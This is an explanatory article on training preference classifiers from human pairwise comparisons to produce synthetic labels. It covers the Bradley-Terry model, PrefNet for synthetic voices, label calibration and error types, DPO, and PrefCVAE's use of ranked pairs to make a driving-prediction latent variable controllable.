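# Training a preference classifier on human comparisons to generate synthetic preferences

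## Background: from human comparisons to synthetic ones

A preference classifier is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs a person would choose. The outputs might be two chatbot answers, two recordings of a synthetic voice or two predicted paths for a car. Developers train the classifier on pairs that people have judged, then run it on pairs that nobody has judged. Its predictions, called synthetic preferences, become training data for another model. A few thousand human judgements can produce millions of labels this way. But because the second model learns from the classifier's predictions, it also learns the classifier's mistakes about what people prefer.

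### Why people compare instead of scoring

Raters disagree about what a number means, so one expert may give a painting 3 out of 5 and another give it 4, even when both would rank it first. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by having 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Similarly, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, found an inter-rater reliability of 0.77 for pairwise comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

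Comparisons are also faster to make than ratings, but they save less time overall than the time per judgment suggests. In the small survey behind *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a comparison took 10.7 seconds on average and a rating took 27.3. But a comparison carries less information, so more are needed. At those speeds, collecting five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take about 38 hours. Ten comparisons per painting, which trained a model about as well, would take about 30. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of items, and 50 paintings make 1,225 pairs. Zhao and colleagues used only half of the possible pairs and still needed 45,900 comparisons, where 3,750 ratings had been enough. The comparisons gave them a ranking with no fixed scale, which cannot show whether even the best painting is good, so they had to add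 some ratings to anchor it.

Models don't always learn better from pairwise comparisons, either. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, trained one network on ratings and another only on judgments of which of two image-caption pairs matched better. The two networks ranked captions almost equally well (rank correlations of 0.812 and 0.804). *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reports that comparisons helped in mathematical reasoning and speech quality but gave no consistent advantage in Atari games.

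Even with comparisons, people agree only moderately. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists earlier figures for how often two raters pick the same winner: 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers, and 60% for music. Random picks would agree 50% of the time. This disagreement limits how often any classifier can match a single rater's label. Where raters agree 63% of the time, a classifier that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater's label in between 63% and about 75% of cases, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

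Human pairs are scarce mostly because they are expensive. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled pair of chatbot answers costs $1.30, while a pair that language models write and label costs one or two cents. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open models on each kind of data at equal cost, and the synthetic data did at least as well at every shared budget up to $1,000. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, on one of two tasks and for two of the three models. But the gains from synthetic data flattened after a few hundred dollars, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the data rather than the budget. The synthetic labels came from a general-purpose language model, not a classifier fitted to human pairs, and another language model judged the results. The study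 is therefore better evidence about the price difference than about the quality of classifier labels.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn comparisons into a training signal is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score r, and the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

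The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. A network that assigns such scores to single outputs is a reward model, and developers fit it by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all judged pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 0.69. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the person picks B, it is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to widen the gap in the first case and narrow it in the second, where the gradient with respect to the gap is more than twice as large. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the gap. A raw score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, which is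 why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating reward models on held-out pairs and downstream results.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model assumes that preferences are never circular, that a single number captures quality, that only score differences matter, and that it makes no difference who judges. People violate all of these assumptions. For example, someone may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone. Annotators also differ from one another, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal how a mixed group of annotators divides into types, which requires rankings of three or more outputs.

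### One score per output, or both outputs at once

*PaTaRM* (2025) points out that a Bradley-Terry reward model trains on pairs of outputs but scores them one at a time in use. Ranking N outputs therefore takes N runs of the network. The alternative is a network that takes both outputs as input and returns the probability that one is preferred, without scoring either. Both designs count as preference classifiers. The joint network can use details that matter only when the outputs are compared side by side, and it can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which no set of scores can.

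However, pairwise comparison requires a lot of compute. Comparing every pair in a group of G outputs takes G(G−1)/2 runs of the model, or 120 for a group of 16. The model's answers may also change when the two outputs swap places. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports substantial inconsistency of this kind in models that judge generated images, particularly the smaller ones.

A network can be designed to rule out that inconsistency. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network to compare vehicles in generated driving videos. The network computes one number for the order (1, 2) and another for the order (2, 1), and takes half the difference as the input to σ. Swapping the images flips the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. On test pairs, this network picked the better image 95% of the time, against 91% for a Bradley-Terry score model built on the same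 image features. However, the rankings in those pairs didn't come from human labels. Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced worse vehicles by giving the video generator less guidance, so the 95% figure doesn't predict how accurately the network would match human preferences.

### PrefNet: a classifier for synthetic voices

*Predicting pairwise preferences between TTS audio stimuli using parallel ratings data* (Valentini-Botinhao, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced PrefNet, an older, small-scale example of this approach. PrefNet predicts which of two synthetic voices listeners will prefer when both speak the same sentence.

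Its training pairs came from ratings in MUSHRA, a standard listening test in which people hear several versions of one sentence side by side and score each on a 100-point scale. Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues labeled each pair of versions on the same screen with the share of listeners who scored one above the other. If 14 of 20 listeners scored A above B, the label is 0.7. They ignored the size of the difference because each listener may use the scale differently. Twelve listening tests from 2014 to 2019 yielded 17,047 pairs.

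PrefNet is a twin network: two copies of one encoder, with identical weights, each turn a recording into a vector. The network subtracts the vector for B from the vector for A to get a difference d, passes d and −d through the same small network f, and outputs

P(A ≻ B) = σ(f(d) − f(−d))

When the recordings swap places, d becomes −d and the bracket changes sign. For example, if f(d) = 0.9 and f(−d) = −0.3, the bracket is 1.2 and the probability is 0.77; after the swap, they are −1.2 and 0.23. The formula guarantees that the two probabilities sum to 1, so the network does not have to learn this from data. If f is linear, the formula reduces to a difference between two scores, as in Bradley-Terry, while a nonlinear f can also represent preferences that cannot be written that way. Training minimised the squared error between prediction and label rather than the cross-entropy, but both losses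 are lowest when the prediction equals the true share of listeners.

Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues split the twelve listening tests into four groups by date, trained the network on three groups and tested it on the fourth. A version without the swap guarantee got 68.8% of the held-out pairs right. Adding the guarantee raised accuracy to 71.0%, and two changes to how the encoder summarises a recording raised it to 74.9%. Accuracy on the training pairs was about 92%, so a good part of what the network learned applied only to those pairs.

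They then tried PrefNet on seven newer listening tests. The original pairs all used the voice of one British male speaker, and most came from older kinds of synthesiser. The newer tests used American female voices and more recent neural synthesisers, and the first five shared a speaker and a type of synthesiser. The table gives the percentage of pairs that PrefNet got right on tests 2 to 7, for three choices of training data.

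| Training data | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 | Test 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,047 older pairs | 46.6 | 55.4 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| 2,160 pairs from test 1 | 72.9 | 75.5 | 67.8 | 84.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 |
| Older pairs, then test 1 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 83.6 | 65.5 | 63.5 |

When trained on the large set, PrefNet was near chance on most of the new voices. When trained on an eighth as many pairs from a closely related test, it did far better, except on test 7, which included an additional synthesiser. The large-set model's labels for test 2 would have been slightly less accurate than random ones, and nobody could have foreseen this from the 74.9% score in the earlier experiment. A held-out score measures how well a classifier does on outputs like those it was trained on, but synthetic labelling often involves outputs that are different.

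### What a fitted model can recover

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse this mathematically without assuming that true scores exist. For every pair there is some true probability that A wins, whatever produced it. They prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the true ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data.

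If the true probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry form and the network is flexible enough, then enough data recovers them for the kinds of pairs in the data, though this is not guaranteed for other pairs. If the probabilities do not fit the form, the result is the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. When all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three outputs equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, and more data does not change this.

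Pukdee and colleagues simulated a milder version of this failure. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the Bradley-Terry form held and 6.6 where it did not, although the scores converged on the same target in both cases. They also show that the form holds if, for each prompt, winners and losers are drawn independently from separate sources. They are not independent when someone writes the better answer by editing the worse one.

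How fast a model learns depends on two further quantities. The margin is the gap between the true scores of two outputs, and a wide margin lets the model rank them correctly despite some estimation error. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on general chatbot answers. Pairs from HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour, had wide margins but low connectivity to the test, and gave 74.0% accuracy. Pairs from the discussion site Reddit had narrower margins but much higher connectivity, and gave 78.4% accuracy. Training pairs from the same source as the test did best, at 82.2%. The synthetic test labels came from a reward model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built in *Skywork-Reward-V2*,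 so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

### The pipeline, and three uses for the classifier

In outline the method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outputs.
2. Developers fit a preference classifier to those choices and check it on pairs they held back.
3. The classifier labels new pairs.
4. Another model trains on the new labels.

The classifier is the teacher, and the model in step 4 is the student. The student may be a second classifier, a reward model, or the generator whose outputs people originally compared.

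Large projects combine human and model labels in more complicated ways. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from public sources. People checked a small set, and language models labelled a larger one using the human-checked pairs as examples. The team then trained a Bradley-Terry model on the result and chose which pairs to label next based on where it disagreed with the human labels. The human work stopped after eight rounds, with about a million pairs. The team used two reward models, one of them trained only on human-verified pairs, to guide their selection from the rest, and the final training set contained 26 million pairs.

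A trained classifier can do three jobs in such a pipeline. One is to supply fixed labels. The classifier labels a set of pairs once, and the student trains on the saved labels. Any mistakes in those labels stay the same throughout training.

The classifier can also select pairs. Liu and colleagues kept a pair's existing label when their reward model was confident that it was right, and checked the rest further. SURF, a method from robotics research, keeps only pairs the classifier is confident about. Selection changes which kinds of pairs the student trains on, even if every remaining label is correct.

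The classifier can also pass gradients to a generator. The generator produces two outputs, the frozen classifier compares them, and the training program works backwards through the classifier to find how changing each output would affect the comparison, and then how to adjust the generator's weights. This requires outputs that can vary by small amounts, such as pixels or the coordinates of a path. Words can't vary this way, so text generators need a workaround. The classifier's errors also matter more here than in its other uses, because the generator moves in whatever direction raises the classifier's output, whether or not a person would see an improvement.

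Zhang and colleagues used their vehicle judge in a way that falls between training on fixed labels and passing gradients through the classifier. At each training step, a copy of the video generator, whose weights were a running average of the generator's own, produced 16 candidates for a scene. The classifier compared all of them, and each candidate's share of wins became its reward. This gave new labels at every step without passing a gradient through the classifier. The labels were close to on-policy but not strictly so, because they compared outputs of a copy that lagged behind the model being trained.

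### Hard and soft labels, and two kinds of error

A hard label records only which response is preferred, while a soft label gives the probability of a preference, such as PrefNet's 0.7. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 verdicts on each pair from their language model, in random order, and used the majority choice as a hard label. The student is therefore trained on the same label whether the vote was 17 to 15 or 32 to 0.

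Soft labels keep that difference only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people choose each output. Among all the pairs to which it assigns 0.8, for example, people should choose the first output 80% of the time. A classifier can be accurate without being calibrated. Suppose one picks the right output in 75% of pairs but always gives its pick a probability of 0.99. Its hard labels are as good as those of a calibrated classifier with the same accuracy, but its soft labels would teach a student to be nearly certain of preferences that are wrong a quarter of the time. A filter that kept only confident pairs would keep all of them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers needs only to rank them correctly, not to give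 the right probabilities. That is fair for picking answers, but it does not apply to soft labels or confidence thresholds.

The harm a wrong label does depends on the type of error. Random error doesn't depend on the content of the two outputs. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and a faulty process randomly flips one label in five. The observed share for A becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The preference looks weaker than it is, but A still wins, and more comparisons make that clearer. A stays ahead as long as the process flips fewer than half the labels.

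Systematic error follows a feature of the outputs and so repeats across pairs. If a classifier has learned that the sharper image is the better one, it will make the same mistake on every pair where that rule fails, and generating more labels won't remove the error. Zhang and colleagues expected this shortcut, so before training they blurred some of the good vehicle images and artificially sharpened bad ones to make sharpness a less reliable sign of quality. The PrefNet experiments appear to include a clear example of systematic error. One version of MOSNet, a rival network that predicts a rating for each recording separately, picked the voice that listeners preferred in only 31.4% of the 720 pairs in test 7. Random error can push accuracy towards 50%, but to score this far below 50% over that many pairs, the network must have been detecting a real difference between the voices and ranking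 them in the wrong order.

Some errors fit neither description. People make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality, and these mistakes depend on the content but favour no particular feature. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who make such mistakes, with between 5% and 38% of labels wrong. When fewer than 10% were wrong, Bradley-Terry models did better than a cruder method, an ordinary classifier that predicts from one response alone whether it won its comparison. Above 10%, the classifier did better.

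### The models that learn from the labels

A variational autoencoder is a generative model made of two networks. An encoder compresses an example, say a recorded car path, into a range of plausible values for a short list of numbers, z. A decoder turns z back into a path. The numbers in z are latent variables: they appear nowhere in the data, and the model uses them internally to account for how examples differ. The training loss has two parts,

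loss = reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over z for the example x, p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard bell curve in each dimension, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again. The second part keeps the encoder's values close to the bell curve, so that after training one can draw a random z from it, run the decoder and get a plausible new path. A conditional variational autoencoder gives both networks extra information, such as the last few seconds of traffic, and z then covers what that information leaves open.

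No term in this loss refers to speed or aggressiveness, so a latent dimension may happen to track aggressiveness, mix it with other factors, or have no effect. Comparisons can give the dimension a specific meaning, because "a higher z should give the more aggressive of two paths" is a statement about pairs. PrefCVAE, a driving-prediction method, trains a latent variable on ranked pairs for this purpose.

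Best-of-N sampling involves no further training. The model generates N outputs for one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Sun and colleagues used it with N = 500 to evaluate their reward models because it takes far less compute than training a new language model for each of more than 12,000 experimental runs.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of its starting point, π_ref. For a prompt x with winner w and loser l, the loss as Banerjee and colleagues write it is

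loss = −log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)]

Δ measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the winner than that of the loser since training began, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. At the start, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's log-probability then rises by 2 and the loser's falls by 1, Δ is 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.55. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. The formula treats human and synthetic labels the same way, and a pair with the wrong winner pushes the generator just as hard in the wrong direction.

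## PrefCVAE: giving a latent variable meaning through ranked pairs

A self-driving car has to plan around what other drivers might do next, so its prediction software generates several possible paths for each nearby vehicle. When the predictor is a conditional variational autoencoder, each path comes from a different random draw of the latent variables, and nobody knows beforehand which behaviour a draw will produce. Suppose the car is about to merge in front of a van. The planner, the program that chooses the car's own path, needs to check whether the merge is still safe if the van speeds up. The predictor has no setting for a faster van, so the planner can sample twenty futures and still not get one in which the van speeds up.

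*Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment* (Cao, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) uses PrefCVAE to add such a setting. PrefCVAE reserves one latent dimension for a chosen attribute and trains it on ranked pairs of paths. The method began in Cao's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Explanatory Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Supervision* (2024), which presented it mainly as a way to make a predictor's latent variables explainable.

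The attribute in the experiments is average speed, which a program can calculate exactly from a path, so a formula ranked every pair and no person labelled anything. The experiments therefore test the loss function only with error-free rankings. They don't cover attributes such as aggressiveness, which have no agreed formula and for which comparisons would be most useful. Cao and colleagues leave richer attributes to future work, and mention Social Value Orientation, a measure of how much weight a driver gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own.

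### The predictor that PrefCVAE modifies

The underlying model is AgentFormer, which Yuan, Weng and colleagues (2021) built to predict the paths of all the vehicles or pedestrians in a scene together. Each vehicle n has its own latent vector z_n, which they call its latent intent (for example, whether the driver is about to turn left or right).

During training, the encoder receives both the past and the recorded future. The KL term pulls the encoder's distribution over z_n towards the output of the prior, a separate network that receives only the past and replaces the fixed bell curve described above. The decoder generates the future path one time step at a time. After training, there is no recorded future to encode, so the latents must come from the prior or another source.

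Random draws from the prior often give similar paths. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by training a sampler network after the others. It chooses a whole set of latent vectors at once and is penalized when the resulting paths lie close together. The paths are more varied, but it is no easier to control how they vary. The third path in the set might be a left turn in one scene and a gentle stop in the next, and the planner would have to inspect the paths to tell which.

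Cao and colleagues left this sampler out so that it would not affect their results. They also replaced the bell-shaped latent distributions with Beta distributions, which cover only the range from 0 to 1, and restricted the parameters so that each distribution peaks inside that range. They chose a limited range because the attribute is also limited in the data, where the recorded vehicles have a slowest and a fastest average speed. The change also keeps the latent values positive, which the preference loss requires because it takes the logarithm of a ratio of two of them.

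### One training step

The preference part of a training step works as follows:

1. The training program draws two values for the speed latent, z0 and z1, where z1 is the larger.
2. The decoder turns each value into a path for the same vehicle in the same traffic. These are y0 and y1.
3. A formula computes the average speed of each path, m(y0) and m(y1), and converts the difference into a probability that one path is faster than the other.
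4. The program adds a penalty that grows with the probability that y0, the path from the smaller latent value, is the faster one.

For the conversion in step 3, Cao and colleagues use σ(0.5Δv), where Δv is the speed difference in metres per second. A difference of 0.5 m/s gives a probability of 0.56, and a difference of 6 m/s gives 0.95. The formula always favours the faster path, and more strongly when the gap is wider.

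The penalty reduces to

loss = w · σ(η[m(y0) − m(y1)]), with w = ((r − 1)/(r + 1)) · log r and r = z1/z0

where η is the 0.5 from the conversion. Take z0 = 0.2 and z1 = 0.8. Then r is 4, and w is (3/5) × log 4, or about 0.83. If the decoder gets the order wrong and produces speeds of 8 m/s for y0 and 6 m/s for y1, the difference is 2, σ(0.5 × 2) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.61. If it produces 6 m/s for y0 and 8 m/s for y1, the difference is −2, σ(−1) is 0.27, and the loss is 0.22. Two equally fast paths would give 0.42, which is roughly what an untrained decoder gets, since the latent has little effect on its output.

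The program multiplies this penalty by a weight λ and adds it to AgentFormer's ordinary loss. The gradient passes through the speed formula to the decoder's weights, as it would through a frozen classifier. A person's answer to "which is faster?" has no gradient, so training on human labels would require an additional component that provides one, such as a trained classifier.

### How the loss behaves

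The weight w measures how badly a reversed ranking would contradict the latent values. Bradley and Terry's model can also be written with positive strengths instead of scores, so that an output with strength 0.8 beats one with strength 0.2 in 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80% of comparisons. With latent values of 0.8 and 0.2 as the strengths, w is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between that 80:20 split and the reverse, 20:80. When z0 and z1 are nearly equal, w is close to zero and the pair hardly matters.

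But w depends on the ratio of the latent values, so pairs with the same gap can have different weights. The pairs (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) both have a gap of 0.4, but the first has a weight of 1.07 and the second 0.17. Training therefore pushes about six times as hard for the right order at the slow end of the scale as at the fast end, even though the fast end matters more when a planner has to avoid a speeding van.

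The loss also has no target for the speed difference, because the penalty keeps shrinking as y1 gets faster relative to y0, however large the gap already is. The 80:20 split therefore doesn't make the model aim for a gap that gives a probability of 0.8. In the worked example, the gradient with respect to the speed difference has the same magnitude whether the order is right or wrong, about 0.08 per m/s before multiplying by λ. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, has a larger gradient for wrongly ranked pairs. The main limit on the speed gap in PrefCVAE is the rest of the loss, which requires the decoder to reproduce recorded paths.

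The gradient almost disappears for a pair that is badly wrong. If y0 were 10 m/s faster than y1, the gradient would be about 0.003, some thirty times smaller than in the example. That could help when labels are unreliable, because a single absurd pair can't dominate training, but it has no such benefit when the labels come from an exact oracle. It could also leave a model stuck if it learned the order backwards.

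Because both paths in a pair start from the same traffic, the loss only fixes the order within one scene. A latent value of 0.9 means "faster than this vehicle would go at 0.5", so a van at 0.9 in a traffic jam may well be slower than a van at 0.1 on an open road. A planner can use the latent to request a faster version of a prediction, but not one that is 3 m/s faster. For that, it would have to decode several values and measure the resulting speeds. This is easy for speed but would be much harder for aggressiveness.

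### Results on nuScenes

The experiments use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. The model takes four frames of past movement, spaced half a second apart, and predicts the next twelve (six seconds). Cao and colleagues trained every model from scratch, with and without the preference loss, for 30 epochs (passes through the training data).

The control test varied the speed latent from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and checked whether the average speed of the predicted path rose with it. A violation is a case where the higher latent value gives the slower path. Without the preference loss, the model had violations for 82.28% of agents (the vehicles whose paths it predicts). The best result with the preference loss was 0.10%. The test set contains 9,041 agents in 138 scenes, so these rates correspond to more than 7,400 agents without the loss and about nine with it.

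A planner has to deal with every vehicle around it at once, so Cao and colleagues also count the scenes with at least one violation. This measure is much stricter because each scene has about 65 agents. Nine violating agents could affect up to nine scenes, or 6.5% of the total. An earlier version of the paper reports a different set of runs, in which one model had violations for 2.18% of agents but in 38% of scenes.

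However, the violation rate only measures order. A model whose predictions at 0.1 and 0.9 differed by only a few centimetres per second could have a violation rate of zero and still be useless to a planner. Cao and colleagues separately measure the range of speeds that the latent covers.

Prediction accuracy hardly changed. For the main measure, minADE5, the model draws five futures, and the evaluation program computes the average distance between each predicted path and the recorded one, then keeps the smallest. A second measure, minFDE5, does the same using only the final position. Two details limit what a developer can conclude from the accuracy result.

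First, the PrefCVAE paper compares its method with a weakened AgentFormer. Yuan and colleagues trained AgentFormer for 100 epochs with their sampler, and report a minADE5 of 1.86 metres and a minFDE5 of 3.89 metres on nuScenes. In the earlier version of the PrefCVAE paper, the modified model had errors of 2.62 and 5.62 metres without the preference loss, about 40% higher on both measures. The preference loss may be just as harmless in a stronger predictor, but that would be a harder test because the model would have more accuracy to lose.

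The accuracy figures come from ordinary sampling, with no value assigned to the speed latent. They show that adding the control did not make the predictor worse in normal use, but they can't be used to judge whether the steered paths are realistic, because the dataset contains only what each driver did, not what the same driver would have done in more of a hurry. Someone would have to judge those paths for plausibility, for instance by checking whether a "fast" van still brakes for the car in front.

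Cao and colleagues also set the latent for one vehicle while drawing the others at random. In their example, only that vehicle's behaviour changed. This is convenient when a planner needs to vary one driver at a time, and they take it as a sign that the model learns each vehicle's latent independently. But AgentFormer decodes all the vehicles together so that one driver's intent can influence the others. If a van accelerates towards the car ahead and the car's driver never reacts, the prediction has lost some of the interaction the base model was designed to capture. One illustrated scene isn't enough to tell whether this happens regularly.

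### How much preference data the method needs

People can't label every pair, so Cao and colleagues tested what happens when most pairs have no label. They randomly dropped pairs from the preference loss and called the share that remained the use rate, ν. With a use rate of 0.25, three in four pairs are dropped, and the model learns from those vehicles only through the ordinary loss.

Control depends on the product of the use rate and the loss weight, λν, and appears once that product reaches 1.6. This requires a tenth of the pairs at a weight of 16, or a twentieth at a weight of 32. The product is the average weight of the preference loss over many training steps. Dropping half the pairs and doubling the weight therefore leaves the average pull on the decoder unchanged, though the pull varies more from step to step because it comes from fewer examples.

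The existence of a threshold fits findings on older methods of this kind. *On the Joint Minimization of Regularization Loss Functions* (2025), a study of music generation, examines methods that tie a latent dimension to a measured attribute of each training example. One version penalises the distance between the latent value and the attribute, and a looser one, by Pati and Lerch, requires only that the two rise together. In both, the attribute term can conflict with the KL term. If the KL term dominates, the latent variable follows its prior distribution and tracks the attribute poorly. The looser version also needs careful balancing of the two terms' weights. PrefCVAE adds its preference loss to a model with the same kind of KL term, so the KL term may dominate if the preference loss is too weak.

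The figure of 1.6 is best read as a rough guide. In the runs from the earlier version of the paper, the threshold was slightly higher, and two settings with a product of exactly 1.6 failed. A weight of 8 with a use rate of 0.2 left violations for 57% of agents, and a weight of 32 with a use rate of 0.05 left them for 39%. The rate was 2.18% at a product of 2 and 0.21% at 3.2. Because the change from no control to nearly complete control is abrupt, a developer who tries one setting just below the threshold could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

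The use rate is also a weaker guide to labelling effort than it seems, because PrefCVAE's pairs are on-policy. The decoder produces them during training, and its paths change as its weights change, so using a tenth of the pairs in each epoch means labelling new pairs every epoch. With a formula as the oracle, this takes no human work. Human labellers would have to answer new questions for as long as training continued, or someone would have to collect their answers in advance and find a way to apply them to paths that nobody has judged.

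In the earlier version, a use rate of 0.25 even gave a lower violation rate than using every pair. Cao and colleagues suggest that using fewer pairs reduces overfitting, because a model trained on all of them may also learn their random noise. This is possible, since two paths can differ in ways unrelated to speed, but the speed labels contain no noise. The difference in violation rate was also small, and training runs with identical settings can differ by much more.

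### The choice of random seed

A random seed sets the network's starting weights, among other things, and generative models of this type are known to give different results from one seed to the next. Cao and colleagues ran each experiment with three seeds and reported the best result in their tables. The 0.10% violation rate is one of these best results, and the average performance across seeds is poor.

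A poor average violation rate alongside a best run of almost zero means that at least one of the other two runs largely failed. A developer who trained PrefCVAE once, with the same settings, would have a substantial chance of getting a model with no usable control. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate that chance or to compare settings reliably, because one setting may look better only because it had a luckier seed. The same caveat applies to the threshold in λν.

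For average speed, the remedy is to train several models, use the formula to measure each one's violation rate on held-back scenes, and keep a good one. These scenes have to be different from those in the final test, or the reported rate will be too optimistic. If only people can judge the attribute, choosing among the runs requires more human labelling. If the developer uses a classifier's labels instead, the choice will favour the run that best matches the classifier's errors, which may not be the run that people would pick.

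### Reading the latent back from a path

A planner might also use the latent in reverse, to infer a driver's behavior from an observed path. After tracking a van for a few seconds, it could encode the van's path, obtain a value such as 0.8, and treat the driver as fast from then on. Cao's thesis aims for a system that can estimate such measurable attributes of other road users as well as generate adjustable predictions.

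Cao and colleagues tested the encoder on paths that the model had generated. They set the speed latent to each of the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, decoded paths for all the agents in the test set, and fed these paths back into the encoder. They fitted a Beta distribution to the encoded values for each setting. An ideal encoder would give nine narrow spikes, one at each original value. They measured how far apart the nine distributions were, how much probability each gave to its original value, and how far its peak lay from that value.

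The encoder trained with PrefCVAE recovered the values much better than the base model's. In the earlier version of the paper, the average distance between peak and original value was 0.166 for the base model and 0.009 for the best PrefCVAE model. The base model did only a little better than an encoder that ignored the path and always returned 0.5, which would have an average distance of 0.222.

These results show that the encoder and decoder agree, but not that the encoder can infer the speed of a real vehicle, because the test used no recorded paths. Two networks trained together can share a code that works only between them. For example, the decoder's paths might contain a small regularity that varies with z, and the encoder could rely on it even though no human driver produces anything similar. Cao writes in the thesis abstract that the learned latent values better represent the information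 "contained in the data", which is a stronger claim than a test on generated paths can support.

The encoder may also work on real paths. Once the decoder turns high latent values into fast paths, the encoder has to assign a high value to a fast recorded path, or the decoder will reconstruct it badly and the ordinary loss will rise. This pressure is weaker if other latent dimensions also carry speed information, which the preference loss does not prevent. Cao and colleagues trained only one dimension to have a meaning, and they expect training several at once to be difficult because latent factors tend to be correlated.

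The recorded paths in nuScenes would allow a direct test. One could take vehicles with similar pasts, encode what each did next, and check whether the faster ones received higher values.

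## Replacing PrefCVAE's exact ranking with a classifier trained on human labels

PrefCVAE uses the speed formula to rank two generated paths and to calculate how the speed difference would change if the decoder moved a point on either path slightly. The decoder can't learn from the ranking without this derivative. A person can rank two paths by aggressiveness but can't supply the derivative.

Suppose the two latent values are 0.2 and 0.8, and a person's answer, recorded as 0 or 1, replaces the formula's probability in the loss. If the person finds the path from 0.8 more aggressive, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If they pick the other path, it is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The loss is higher for the wrong order, but the label has no effect on training. The program drew both latent values at random and the label is a fixed number, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoder's weights is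 zero.

### Three ways around the missing derivative

Cao and colleagues propose three ways to train PrefCVAE on human labels. They have not tested any of them.

One proposal is to use a frozen Bradley-Terry model, fitted to human comparisons of paths, as the oracle. Its score s replaces average speed in the loss, which becomes w · σ(η[s(y0) − s(y1)]), and the gradient passes through the model to the decoder. This is the only proposal that needs a preference classifier. People can finish comparing paths before PrefCVAE's training begins, because the classifier can score every new pair the decoder produces.

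Another option is to re-encode the pair. The decoder generates two paths, a person ranks them, and the program feeds both back into the encoder, which gives each a latent value. The human label is the target for their order, so if the person called y1 more aggressive, the loss falls as the encoder's value for y1 rises relative to its value for y0. The label is still a constant, but the loss now compares it with values that depend on the network's weights.

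The remaining proposal is a likelihood-ratio loss. The decoder defines a probability distribution over paths, so the program can calculate each path's likelihood at a given latent value. The label determines which path should become more likely relative to the other, and the gradient comes from the likelihoods. DPO uses human labels on text in much the same way.

Re-encoding and the likelihood ratio keep a classifier's errors out of the latent, but they need many more human labels if the pairs are on-policy. Even if the training set had only as many vehicles as the test set (9,041), labelling a tenth of the pairs in each of 30 epochs would take about 27,000 judgements. Recorded paths would need fewer labels because people would label them only once, and both losses could in principle use them.

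In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on recorded pairs in a similar way. People drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, deliberately varying their style. An encoder trained with a Bradley-Terry loss learned to give the more aggressive of two recorded moments a higher "style value", and the rest of the network learned to generate driving from that value. The user then sets the value with a slider. In the illustrated scenes, higher values led to faster turns and more overtaking. However, a scoring rule ranked the pairs, so *STAGE* doesn't test human labels either.

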